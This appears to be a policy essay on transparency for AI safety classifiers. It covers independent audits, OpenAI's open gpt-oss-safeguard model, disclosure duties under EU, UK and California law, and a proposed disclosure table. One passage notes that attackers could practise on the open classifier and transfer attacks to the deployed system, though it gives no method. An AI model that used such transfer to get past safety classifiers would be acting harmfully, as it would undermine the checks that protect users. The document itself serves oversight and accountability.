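An outside institute can study a company's internal policies and unreleased safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute has done at OpenAI, without giving the same information to attackers. The public then depends on what the institute is allowed to report. A statement that experts tested the system is weak evidence unless they also disclose what access they had, how many hours they spent and what they found. Hartmann and colleagues recommend auditors who are independent of the people maintaining a tool, and a published account of what changed after each finding.

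Anyone can run gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model based on OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, and read its reasoning for each verdict. Outsiders can therefore study a model closely related to a production classifier, although they still can't test the deployed system this way. The similarity could also help attackers, who can practise on the open model and then try the same attacks on ChatGPT. Benchmark scores don't show how often that would work.

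OpenAI has also published policies. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), it released teen safety rules as prompts that developers can give to gpt-oss-safeguard. Critics can dispute the wording of such rules, and developers can change them, without knowing OpenAI's thresholds.

A sensible arrangement for most harms is to publish the policy, versions and error rates, and let vetted evaluators examine the rest. The case for publishing the weights is strongest when the service covers many languages or researchers use its scores as a measurement. It is weakest for weapons classifiers, because one reusable attack could do great damage.

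### Legal disclosure duties in 2026

Hartmann and colleagues name three laws with duties that depend on measuring harmful content: the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act, and the UK's Online Safety Act. The laws differ in how much the public learns about a classifier.

The Digital Services Act requires the most disclosure. It requires online platforms and other intermediaries, apart from small companies, to report on their moderation at least once a year. The reports must describe any automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms and search engines must report every six months and give accuracy separately for each official EU language. A platform that removes a user's post must generally also tell the user whether software made the decision.

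The Act doesn't define accuracy, so reports can give flattering numbers, because harm is rare enough that software can score well without flagging anything. Reports would be much more useful if they gave recall and precision, along with the sample sizes.

The Online Safety Act requires search services and services that let users share content to explain in their terms what proactive technology they use against illegal content and how it works. This duty doesn't require them to publish error rates. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to also test for and reduce serious risks. Most of this information goes to regulators and to companies that build on the models.

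California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is more relevant to weapons classifiers. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They may remove details to protect security or trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows. Operators elsewhere could adopt this practice voluntarily.

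None of these laws requires an operator to publish its classifier's weights or thresholds. Lawmakers wrote the European and British moderation rules mainly for material that users post or search for, and how those rules apply when a chatbot refuses to answer a question or a classifier stops its reply is less clear. A reader who wants error rates for a chatbot's safeguards therefore usually depends on what the company chooses to release.

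### A disclosure list

The items below would let a reader compare a prototype with a deployed system. An operator can publish all of them without releasing weights or a working attack.

| Item | For a prototype | For a deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Full text of the categories and exceptions | The same, with the date of each change |
| Version | Exact weights, template and software settings | A version number for the whole stack, and how long old versions remain available |
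| Data | Sources, languages, labelling instructions and known overlap with tests | The same, in summary where privacy or the law prevents more |
| Action | The threshold behind each reported score | What happens to a flagged message, and how users can appeal |
| Errors | Recall and false-positive rate by category and language, with sample sizes | The same, plus precision from a reviewed sample of live flags |
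| Flag rate | Share of a public collection of ordinary chats, such as WildChat | The same, plus the share of live traffic |
| Cost | Computation and delay on named hardware | Added cost and delay per exchange |
| Attacks | Who attacked it, with what access, for how long and with what result | The same for each major version, with the time taken to fix each failure |
| Omissions | What the researchers withheld or didn't test | What the operator withheld, why, and which outsiders have seen it |
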